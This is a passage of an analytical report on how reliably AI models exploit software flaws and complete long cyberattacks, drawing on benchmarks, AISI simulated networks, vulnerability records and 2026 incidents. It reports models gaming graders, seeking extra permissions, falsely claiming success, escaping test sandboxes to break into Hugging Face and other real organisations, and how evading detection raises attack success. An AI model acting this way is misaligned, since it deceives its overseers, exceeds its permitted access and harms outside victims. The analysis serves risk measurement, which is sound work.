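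The results fit what curl's maintainers found with Anthropic's scanner, that models are better at recognising a fault in code than at judging whether anyone could exploit it. But VEX-Bench tests only that judgement and never requires the agent to attack anything, so a model could do well on it and still be unable to write an exploit. It also has only 22 affected programs, so a difference of two or three programs between models means little.

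### What moves a score besides the model

A model may have seen ExploitBench's answers during training, because all of the benchmark's flaws are public and people have written about many of them. Copying a published exploit doesn't work well, because the memory addresses change in every round. Lee and Brumley think the models drew on general techniques, much as a human specialist would, though they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. The risk grows with time, because they have published the tasks and the records of every public model's attempts, and a later model may have trained on both. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley is chief scientist, released the benchmark together with training environments for the same skill, so a rising score could mean that developers had trained for this test.

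Newer targets avoid the problem for a while. In Anthropic's SCONE-bench, models try to steal money in a simulation from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold funds. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed after every model's training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, so memory can't explain its results. The benchmark's main score, the total money stolen, is less informative. It was $35 million for Mythos Preview and $20 million for the next model, but much of that gap comes from one or two rich contracts, so the score reflects how much money the contracts held as much as the models' skill.

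Models also cheat, or try to. Lee and Brumley searched the records of 615 runs and found 429 submissions that contained a memory address the model had guessed or copied instead of working it out, as a real exploit would. They also found 19 cases in which a model had looked for information about the grader or tried to get more permissions. None of this earned credit, but cheating may work more easily on other tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an evaluation by the testing firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks but, in separate tests, also broke its instructions. This makes a correct answer from GLM-5.3 weaker evidence of skill than it would normally be, though the model's 84.5% on CyberGym may still be accurate.

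Hints have less predictable effects. With hints, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8, partly because its connection failed about three times as often. GPT-5.5 therefore scored almost three times as high as Gemini with hints, but slightly lower without them.

The Decoder suggested that GPT-5.5 might catch up with Mythos Preview if given the same budget, since its runs through Codex cost about a twelfth as much. Lee and Brumley's data make this doubtful. Models that got stuck usually had turns left, and GPT-5.5 made no further progress in escaping the walled-off memory when the harness prompted it to continue. Budgets can still distort comparisons in other ways. ExploitGym's two-hour limit favours models on fast servers, and some models completed eight times as many turns as others. ExploitBench avoids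 this by limiting turns instead of time, but each turn costs several times as much with Mythos Preview as with most other models.

The most careful study of such effects concerns repairs rather than exploits. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) asked a model to repair 112 old bugs from 84 projects, changing one condition at a time. A repair passed the basic test if the input that used to crash the program no longer did.

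- When the instructions explained how to build and test the program, the pass rate for programs in C and C++ rose by about 20%. In Go and Rust, where every project is built in much the same way, the effect was far smaller.
- The model did markedly better when the crashing input came as readable test code instead of raw data.
- Agents with web access sometimes searched for the number of the bug report and copied the official repair. In other cases the answer was already in the project's stored history.
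- Some correct repairs counted as failures because the agent had added tests of its own, which collided with the grader's.

Le and colleagues ran the controlled comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4.0, an old model that was cheap enough to run hundreds of times. A current model may not need to be told how to build a program. The other problems don't depend on the model's age, and a more capable agent might even be better at finding an answer that someone left accessible.

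They also found that passing the basic test often didn't mean the repair was right. In one example, a function in PHP crashed on a certain mixture of inputs. One repair made the function handle mixed inputs correctly, while another made it reject them, including some that PHP is supposed to accept. Both stopped the crash, and only a test written by PHP's own developers showed that the second repair was wrong. On tests of this kind, newer models improved only slightly.

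Like these repair benchmarks, exploit benchmarks have a container, instructions, a time limit and an automatic check, but nobody has yet varied these parts one by one to the same extent. Until somebody does, a gap of a few points between two models from different reports is very weak evidence that one is better. A jump from 0.8% to 72.4% under identical conditions, however, is far too large for any of these effects to explain.

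Lbath and colleagues object that benchmarks use reproduced or planted flaws, so the scores don't show what a system has achieved on real software or how much of the work a person did. No adjustment to the scores removes this limit.

### What a better benchmark would need

A benchmark needs five properties to show whether models are becoming reliable enough to exploit software flaws on their own. Each existing benchmark has some of them.

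| Property | What can go wrong without it | Benchmarks that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets newer than the training data | The model remembers the answer | Epoch AI's Firefox test, SCONE-bench |
| Negative cases | False claims cost nothing | VEX-Bench |
| Several runs per task | A single lucky run passes for skill | SCONE-bench (8), Anthropic's Firefox test (5), ExploitBench and VEX-Bench (3) |
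| Separate results for each type of flaw | Success on easy types hides failure on others | ExploitBench; ExploitGym by type of target |
| A check of the route | The model gets credit for a shortcut or the wrong flaw | ExploitBench, ExploitGym |

CVE-Bench and CyberGym use flaws that were public from the start, and every task in them contains a real flaw. VEX-Bench also used known flaws, but its labels existed nowhere on the web when Shi and colleagues ran their tests. They have since released the data, so this protection against memorized answers will fade.

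The most serious gap is the lack of negative cases, where the flaw can't be exploited, because fabricated results were the obstacle Anthropic described after the GTG-1002 campaign, and a success rate alone doesn't reveal them. ExploitBench could easily add such cases, since every flaw in it already comes with a repaired version of V8. Testers could give a model the repaired version and ask for an exploit as usual. The correct answer would be that the flaw can no longer be exploited. Testers could then count any claim of success as a fabrication, unless the model had found a new flaw, which the grader would notice.

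More runs would be expensive. If a model exploits a flaw in three runs out of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. To show that it fails less than 5% of the time, testers would need 59 successes in a row. At Mythos Preview's average of $204 per run, that comes to about $12,000 for one flaw and almost $500,000 for all 41. That is a large sum for a university, but less than half of what OpenAI spent on its search of the Linux kernel.

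## Whether reliability holds over long attacks with few retries

ExploitBench and similar tests end once a model has exploited one flaw. A real attacker usually has to go on to collect passwords, move from machine to machine and find the data worth stealing. A failure at any step can end the attack, so a model that rarely fails at a single step may still fail to complete most attacks.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

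The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, takes 32 steps to conquer. If a model completes each step with probability s, and the steps are independent, it completes n of them in a row with probability

s^n

This is the pass^k formula applied to different steps instead of repeated runs. With a 95% success rate per step, the model completes all 32 steps 19% of the time. At 99%, it does so 72% of the time. It needs about 97.9% per step for an even chance of completing them all.

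If the model can retry each failed step once, its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%. It then fails a step only when both tries fail, so its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75% (1 − 0.05²).

However, a model repeats a step only if it notices that the step failed. If it notices a share v of its failures and repeats those steps once, its chance per step is

s + (1 − s)vs

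With s at 95%, the chance of completing the attack depends heavily on v.

| Share of failed steps that the model notices | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 71% | 59% |
| 90% | 79% |
| All | 92% |

The 71% figure is based on an impossible task, where GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of its attempts. It may overlook failures less often during an attack, and the next step will often expose a false claim anyway, because a made-up password, for example, won't work. Still, fabricated results could do more harm in a long attack than in a search for flaws, since each one can make the model lose its second try.

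The steps of an attack aren't independent or equally difficult, so the average success rate per step can underestimate or overestimate how often a whole attack will work. Suppose a model fails every step against one network in 20 and completes every step against the other 19. Its average is 95% per step, but it completes 95% of its attacks, instead of the 19% expected if the steps were independent, and retries don't help. Now suppose it completes 31 steps 99.9% of the time and the remaining one 30% of the time. Its average of 97.7% per step would suggest that it completes 48% of its attacks, but it completes only 29%. It therefore helps to know which steps fail, as well as the average.

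### Finding the weak step

In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) recorded how far each run got in small simulated systems to find the step where agents tend to fail. In their main task, an agent has to find a value, carry out 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value to get the final result. They designed it to test whether agents can retain information over a long task.

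Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15 of its runs, including the five with 20 actions in between. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, completed only five of 15. Nine of its ten failures happened because it never found the value, not because it forgot it. Based on the logs, this may have been because it kept trying to get into a remote login service instead of looking at the web services.

To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues ran the eight-action version on 92 new copies of the system. Partway through, some runs received a hint about which services were web services and which was the remote login, while others received a message of the same length with no useful information. Shao and colleagues then repeated the whole experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

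| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, with the hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Found the value, with the useless message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Completed the task after finding the value | 97.6% | 36.1% |
| Completed the whole task, with the useless message | 64.4% | 44.0% |

The hint confirmed the explanation for the older model. The newer model almost always found the value without the hint, and the hint made it worse at finding it. But the newer model then failed at a later step that the older model had rarely got wrong, so it completed fewer tasks overall.

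This result counts against the expectation that each new model will be more dependable than the last, though it comes from one small artificial task and neither Flash model is among the strongest. Shao and colleagues don't know why the newer model failed. They limited every reply from both models to 1,024 tokens, which may have hurt a model that reasons at greater length.

Two of Shao and colleagues' other tasks test how agents recover from setbacks. In one, two of the three versions blocked the agent's first approach. The two Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 runs, finding another way whenever the first was blocked. The other task tested whether agents would retry an approach that had given an unclear result. In 20 runs, none reached a second unclear result, because they generally switched to a different approach. The retry formula, which assumes that a model repeats the same step with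 the same odds, therefore doesn't describe how agents behave. Switching is better than retrying when the first approach can never work, but worse when it failed by bad luck.

### How much shorter the dependable tasks are

Counting steps requires somebody to decide what a step is. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by measuring a task by the time it takes a person. He supposed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of such work, however much of the task it has already done. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

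2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. This is simply its 50% horizon. An agent that gets through Monday's work half the time gets through both Monday's and Tuesday's only a quarter of the time. The horizon at any other success rate p is

h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

so the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

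Ord tested the idea on METR's results for 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was close to the predicted 0.32, given how noisy the data were. Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

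People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of those that took 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. This may be because they were better at correcting themselves, though Ord points out that a mixture of stronger and weaker testers would produce the same pattern.

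He gave up the constant rate in February 2026. As Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

exp(−(t/c)^k)

where c sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models failed less often at every length, but their k hardly changed.

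If a model's failure rate falls as a task goes on, more of its failures come early. Compared with a model that has the same 50% horizon but a constant failure rate, it does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones, so its 99% horizon is shorter. The table below applies three curves to a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours. The last curve, 1/(1 + t/h), is a simple case of the kind METR uses.

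| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 13 min | 2 hours |
| 90% | 1 h 13 min | 21 min | 53 min |
| 99% | 7 min | 25 seconds | 5 min |

The curves agree at a 50% success rate, where METR's data is most reliable, but diverge at the high success rates an attacker with one chance needs. On METR's actual data, Hamilton's curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve did, though both fitted about equally well. Ord concludes that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a factor of 20 would shift when models reach a given 99% horizon by about 20 months.

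The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons also varies between models. Claude Opus 4.5 had an impressive 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. Ord therefore expected its k to be unusually low, as it is for people, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. Ord was puzzled and suspected noise.

### What METR's data can't show

A failure rate that appears to fall during long tasks could also result from mixing easier and harder tasks. Suppose that a model has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and that its failure rate never changes during a task. It completes 45% of the four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 20% of the eight-hour tasks (45% squared), but it completes 36%, nearly all of them from the easier half. Someone who saw only the overall success rates would conclude that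 the model becomes more dependable the longer it works.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations, and proposes using repeated runs instead. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, because the model has to work for two hours without failing either way. If the rate falls during a task, two one-hour successes should be less likely than one two-hour success, because the model goes through the riskier early period twice. If the rate rises, they should be more likely.

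For all five of the strongest models in METR's first set of published runs, both runs succeeded more often than a constant or falling failure rate would allow. This fits a failure rate that rises during a task, as it would if mistakes piled up. Zhao could test five strong models from METR's second set in the same way, and only three gave this result. In a related test limited to tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of ten models did.

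Difficulty may grow faster than the time a person needs, which would also explain even the clear results. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths. There is no good evidence yet that an agent that has got through the first ten hours of an attack is less likely to fail in the eleventh.

Zhao also cites three reanalyses of METR's data that matter for an attacker. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon for succeeding in four out of four attempts is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding in a single attempt. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. As with the financial audit tasks, further attempts change the outcome less often than independence would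 suggest. Moss found that allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is a lower limit, so it can't be used to measure how much better later models are. The tasks also differ from attacks. Ord notes that a program can score all of them, that they involve no other agents, and that they have loose limits on resources. An agent that makes a mistake in one of them can usually try something else without anybody reacting.

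### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's simulated networks are closer to a real attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and represents a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten, according to R&D World. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the failure rate per step would have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6%. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference.

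The newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The model completed all seven steps in only three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. On the same assumptions, the model would have completed about 84% of the steps in Cooling Tower and 98% of those in The Last Ones. The number of steps is evidently a poor guide to how hard an attack is. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two or three of ten attempts, depending on the report, but couldn't solve the shorter Cooling Tower.

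AISI then built Zero Energy with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes Zero Energy as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate Windows domains for office work, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and must gain administrative control of the research domain.

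AISI did not plant a route into Zero Energy, so the attack has no fixed number of steps. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they finished. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

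Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. But the result is hard to explain if every step carried a small, independent chance of failure. The models must have made mistakes over many hours of work, and they evidently recovered from them. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do on earlier ranges.

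The jump from no successes to only successes also resembles the pattern in METR's repeated runs. On a given network, a model with plenty of time and unlimited retries tends to succeed nearly always or nearly never.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. It had also turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The systems lacked all security updates from September 2026 onwards.

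The setup error mentioned earlier was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that they had unintentionally started "from a position of assumed compromise". The next version of Zero Energy will test one starting point outside the network and one inside.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most companies' networks, has no real users or neglected old systems, and doesn't rely on cloud services. Some of this may have made the attack harder, since attackers often get in through old systems and careless users. AISI adds that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each have improved the results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results evidence of a rapid advance since April.

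### When somebody is watching

Zero Energy had no security team, which is the most important limit on what the test shows about an attacker with few retries. Automatic protections could block an action, but nobody investigated afterwards, shut the model out or changed the passwords.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model can repeat a failed step as often as it likes, but each failed try raises the alarm with probability a, which ends the attack. As with an attacker who tries flaw reports one by one, it completes a step before the alarm with probability

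s / (s + (1 − s)a)

Raising this to the power of 32 gives its chance of completing an attack as long as The Last Ones.

| Chance that a failed try raises the alarm | 80% success per try | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (nobody is watching) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 67% | 92% | 98% |
| 20% | 21% | 72% | 94% |
| 50% | 2% | 44% | 85% |
| 100% (no second try) | 0.08% | 19% | 72% |

If nobody is watching, all three models always succeed in the end, so a test without defenders doesn't show which is more reliable. A model could therefore have a perfect record on Zero Energy and still fail fairly often on individual tries. The table also shows that avoiding detection after a failure can help as much as failing less often. A model that succeeds on 95% of its tries and raises the alarm with one failure in five does about as well as a model that succeeds on 99% but never gets a second try.

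Defenders can also notice actions that succeed. If they spotted and stopped 2% of successful steps, even a model that never made a mistake would complete 32 steps only 52% of the time. Training a model to avoid detection would help, but training it to make fewer errors wouldn't. Irregular found little progress on evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Success on evasion tasks went from 51% to 52%, while success on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%.

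Speed may make up for some of this, because a faster model can succeed more often against a monitored network without making fewer mistakes. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of stopping an attack in each hour it lasts, and the models would otherwise always succeed. GPT-6 Astra would succeed 11% of the time at its median of 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed 45% of the time at its median of 15.4 hours, and 76% of the time at the pace of its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes according to Engadget. The 5% is invented, however, and a hurried attack may be easier to notice.

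According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

Haigh was less reassuring about ordinary companies, many of which may be less secure than the simulated one. Help Net Security reports that he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the Centre commonly sees. His first recommendation was to expose fewer systems to the internet. He also advised companies to monitor their networks continuously and fix flaws within hours instead of days.

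Haigh's two judgements are compatible because they concern different kinds of attacker. A spy targeting a particular ministry may get only one chance, and so needs a model that succeeds nearly every time. A criminal who doesn't mind which company pays can respond to each failure by trying another company instead of retrying the same one. A model that completes 19% of its attacks would break into at least one of ten similar companies 88% of the time, if its failures are independent and an alarm at one company doesn't warn the others.

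## What real attacks and public vulnerability records show

If the newest models can break into ordinary companies on their own, as Haigh considers possible, there should be signs of it outside simulations. In 2026, models from several AI companies did break into real organisations without human direction, although the known cases began as tests. But public records don't show attackers moving any faster than before.

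### Tests that became real break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw they had found in another company's software that OpenAI was running. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied some of its private code. They also attacked one other outside service. The software's maker has since fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2026).

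Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or checked their results along the way, and any false claims they made didn't stop the attack. The attack therefore comes close to showing that fabrication is not a barrier, especially since researchers from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' logs at OpenAI. It's less clear how well defended Hugging Face was, because some of its users had left login details exposed on the public internet and the agents found them.

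The attack is much weaker evidence about reliability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them contacted one another and about 700 joined the attack. If each of 700 independent agents had a 0.4% chance of getting in, at least one would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.996^700). The real agents weren't independent, because they shared what they learned, but a large group can clearly succeed even if its members nearly always fail. OpenAI says the agents also tried various other exploits that didn't work.

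One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which never managed to break into AISI's Zero Energy network. Hugging Face may have been an easier target, or the number of agents may explain the different result. The other model, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, carried out much of the attack.

The attack also wasn't stealthy enough for a spy who needed to stay hidden. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the break-in. The log of the attackers' actions contained more than 17,000 events.

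OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Lbath and colleagues mention similar events with models from other laboratories, including Meta.

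Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The 141,000 figure counts the runs Anthropic searched rather than attacks on real systems, so dividing three by it doesn't give a success rate. Incidents also tend to come to light because the attacks succeeded, so they are a biased sample of what models attempt.

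Lbath and colleagues put the July attack at A5, the top of their autonomy scale, but give it only C1 for correctness, meaning that most results hold up. The C1 grade is weak evidence of reliability because their method lets them assign it by judgement when nobody has published a rate. It also covers only the results a system delivers, so failed attempts don't lower it.

### What the public records count

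Lbath and colleagues also looked for effects of AI in public records. The CVE List gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number and a record. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Other collections show when somebody first published exploit code for a flaw.

| Measure | Result | What it can miss |
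|---|---|---|
| Records in the CVE List, January to October | 39,638 in 2025; 89,749 in 2026 | Flaws that attackers keep secret; the tool behind most discoveries |
| Days from a flaw's record to its listing in CISA's catalogue | Median of 2 to 5 in every year since 2022 | Attacks that nobody detects; attacks that use no numbered flaw |
| Days from a flaw's record to the first public exploit code | Median of 1 to 2 from 2020 to 2025; 5 in 2026 | Exploits that their authors keep private |

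The number of public vulnerability records rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, and it was still rising in the autumn. AI probably explains a good part of the increase, but the records aren't enough to tell how much. In each quarter of 2026, only 2.4 to 2.8% of records credited an AI system, which is a minimum because most records don't name any tool. Six of the organisations that issue records, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, accounted for two-thirds of the increase, so changes in how a few organisations publish flaws could explain some of it. But the number of records also rose for every class of flaw and at about two-thirds of the largest issuers.

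The records give some idea of who benefited. The number of records that software makers and projects issued for their own products rose 2.8-fold, while the number from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programs, rose 1.6-fold. In the preceding years, the third parties' numbers had grown faster. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. Newcomers, meaning people and organisations that no earlier record had credited, received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% the year before. If newcomers can now find flaws, criminals presumably can too.

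### Why a steady delay proves little

The delay between the appearance of a flaw's record and its listing as exploited has not shortened. In every year since 2022, CISA listed 24 to 30% of the flaws on or before the day their record appeared, and that share shows no trend either. This is some evidence against a wave of faster, AI-built attacks, but the measure would miss quite a lot.

It includes only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their record, so recent flaws need time to qualify, and the 2026 figure stops in mid-July. GLM-5.3 came out in August and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the figure can't reflect attacks on flaws published after either release.

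A median also doesn't measure how many attacks there were. If attackers used AI to exploit twice as many flaws at the same speed, the median would stay the same. If AI moved a tenth of the attacks to the day of the record, the median would probably shift by a day or less, which would be hard to distinguish from its usual variation between 2 and 5 days.

CISA may also list a flaw well after the attack that used it. On 19 July, some of OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to gain more control over OpenAI's own systems. CISA listed the flaw in late August, after OpenAI had published its account of the incident, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*. SecurityWeek knew of no other attacks that used the flaw. The entry therefore records an accident at an AI company, but somebody who only counted entries would take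 it for an ordinary attack.

Figures from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, seem to contradict CISA's. Lbath and colleagues report that Mandiant found the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the repair in 2018 and 2019, but only 5 days after it in 2023. For 2025 the estimate was −7 days, where a negative number means the attack came before the repair. But Mandiant uses a mean, and a few long-running zero-day attacks can lower it. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the repair and a tenth flaw 97 days before it, the mean is −7 days and the median is 3. AI also can't have caused most of the fall, which happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

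Public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026 than in earlier years. People may have been unable to keep up with twice as many flaws. Attackers who can get a model to write an exploit also need published code less and have no reason to share their own.

Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. This lack of measurement is not strong evidence that attackers hardly use them, as a measured share of zero would be. Hugging Face recognised the July attack as AI-driven, but the victim of a smaller attack might be unable to tell an agent from a person using ordinary hacking tools.

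### Defenders who keep up, or attacks that nobody sees

Models do very well in tests, but the records of attacks look much as they did before. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have coped with the additional flaws, that attackers may not yet use AI at scale, or that they may use it in ways the catalogues don't capture. They add that the records can't show which explanation is right.

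Some defenders have kept up. Chrome's developers repaired flaws credited to an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, faster than they repaired flaws from other outside reports. Other projects have a backlog. By November 2026, maintainers of third-party software had repaired only 5% of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly, and 25% of the 1,871 that a security firm had reviewed first. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws before they are repaired.

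Attacks can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic had transcripts of the January incident with Opus 4.6 in its files but didn't find them until August. CISA has no such transcripts of criminals' attacks. Its catalogue lists only flaws with CVE numbers, so it also can't record a break-in with a stolen password, or one through the missing access check on the invoice website, since a mistake in a single company's website normally doesn't get a CVE number.

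### Five models and one PHP exploit

Attackers may also lack the best models. A pair of flaws called php2shell provides a small test of this. A researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol to find them in PHP, which runs about 69% of websites with an identifiable server language. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the details became public.

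Many people then expected attackers to take over websites on a large scale, but Hacktron, a security firm that uses AI models to find flaws, saw mostly scanning and failed attempts. CISA had not listed either flaw by 26 October, but that was only five days after the fix came out and may have been too early to expect a listing.

Hacktron suspected that the attackers' models weren't good enough. To test this, it gave five models an exploit that worked on one setup and asked them to adapt it to another, a realistic copy of a wiki site. The models could reach the target only over the network, as an outside attacker would.

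| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Solved | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Not solved | Over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not solved | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not solved | Over 18 h | $120 |

The two closed models succeeded and the three open-weight ones failed, as Hacktron had expected. But this is weak evidence, because each model has only one result on one target. If all five models were equally good and two succeeded, there would be a one in ten chance that those two were the closed models.

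The result appears to conflict with Anthropic's comparison, in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3 did get the PHP exploit working on its own machine, and failed only against the remote target. In ExploitBench, by contrast, a model attacks the exact version of the program it has practised on. Open-weight models may therefore have caught up at writing exploits but not yet at making them work on a system they can't inspect.

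Hacktron reports that open models also needed constant help with other difficult exploits, but gives no figures. It considers open models good enough to find and exploit common website flaws cheaply. A lack of good models could therefore explain why criminals seldom use the hardest exploits, but not why they haven't attacked ordinary websites more often. Criminals also don't depend entirely on open models, since the GTG-1002 group used Claude.

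If access is the main reason, the gap should narrow as open-weight models improve. Lbath and colleagues estimate that these models match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put GLM-5.3 about four months behind.

### Adapting the exploit, and getting paid for it

Hacktron's test also supports a different explanation, that an exploit has to be adapted to each target. Even the best model, starting from a working exploit, took three and a half hours and $100 to attack one new set-up. That is cheap for an attacker targeting one company, but attacking 10,000 websites at that price would cost $1 million. The real figure would be lower, because many websites share a set-up and an attacker could reuse the adapted exploit.

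An exploit that works reliably on a private copy can fail on a live server for reasons unrelated to the AI model that wrote it. This happened in a public contest, though not a controlled test, in which somebody offered a Bitcoin key to anyone who could break into a server through php2shell. Hacktron asked Mythos to try, and the model had an exploit working on a local copy in under two hours. On the real server, other contestants' attacks kept crashing the program, and the exploit still hadn't worked more than five hours after the start.

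Criminals also need to make money. Hacktron argues that stolen source code and customer data are hard to sell, that crime takes a lot of organisation, and that offenders risk prison. It expects attackers to target things they can turn directly into money, such as cryptocurrency and access to paid AI services. Better exploits would do little to remove these limits, so on this view the gap could persist even after criminals have excellent models.

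Old flaws may be enough for attackers. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. An attacker with many unrepaired systems to choose from has little reason to pay for a new exploit.

Unreliable models could also deter criminals, and the July attack doesn't rule this out. OpenAI's agents had hundreds of helpers and faced no criminal punishment, so a failed attempt carried little risk. A criminal has more to lose if an agent sets off an alarm or reports a break-in that never happened. The public records don't contain enough evidence to distinguish this explanation from the others.

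### What attackers' own campaigns could reveal

Reports on real campaigns could help if they gave the share of an agent's claims that turned out to be false, but they more often give the number of victims, the speed or the cost. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 report by the firm Gambit Security on a continuing campaign in which autonomous agents were breaking into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. They count the report among their evidence that open-weight models can confirm flaws without human help. If the description is accurate, criminals already run such attacks cheaply against ordinary websites.

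A price of $25 is compatible with almost any level of reliability. It could cover one attempt by an agent that nearly always succeeds, or ten attempts at $2.50 each, of which one succeeds. The price would also be the same whether the agent admitted the nine failures or reported them as successes. Single attacks, such as the FBI's ARTEX case or the one Google called the first fully autonomous cyberattack, can't provide a success rate either.

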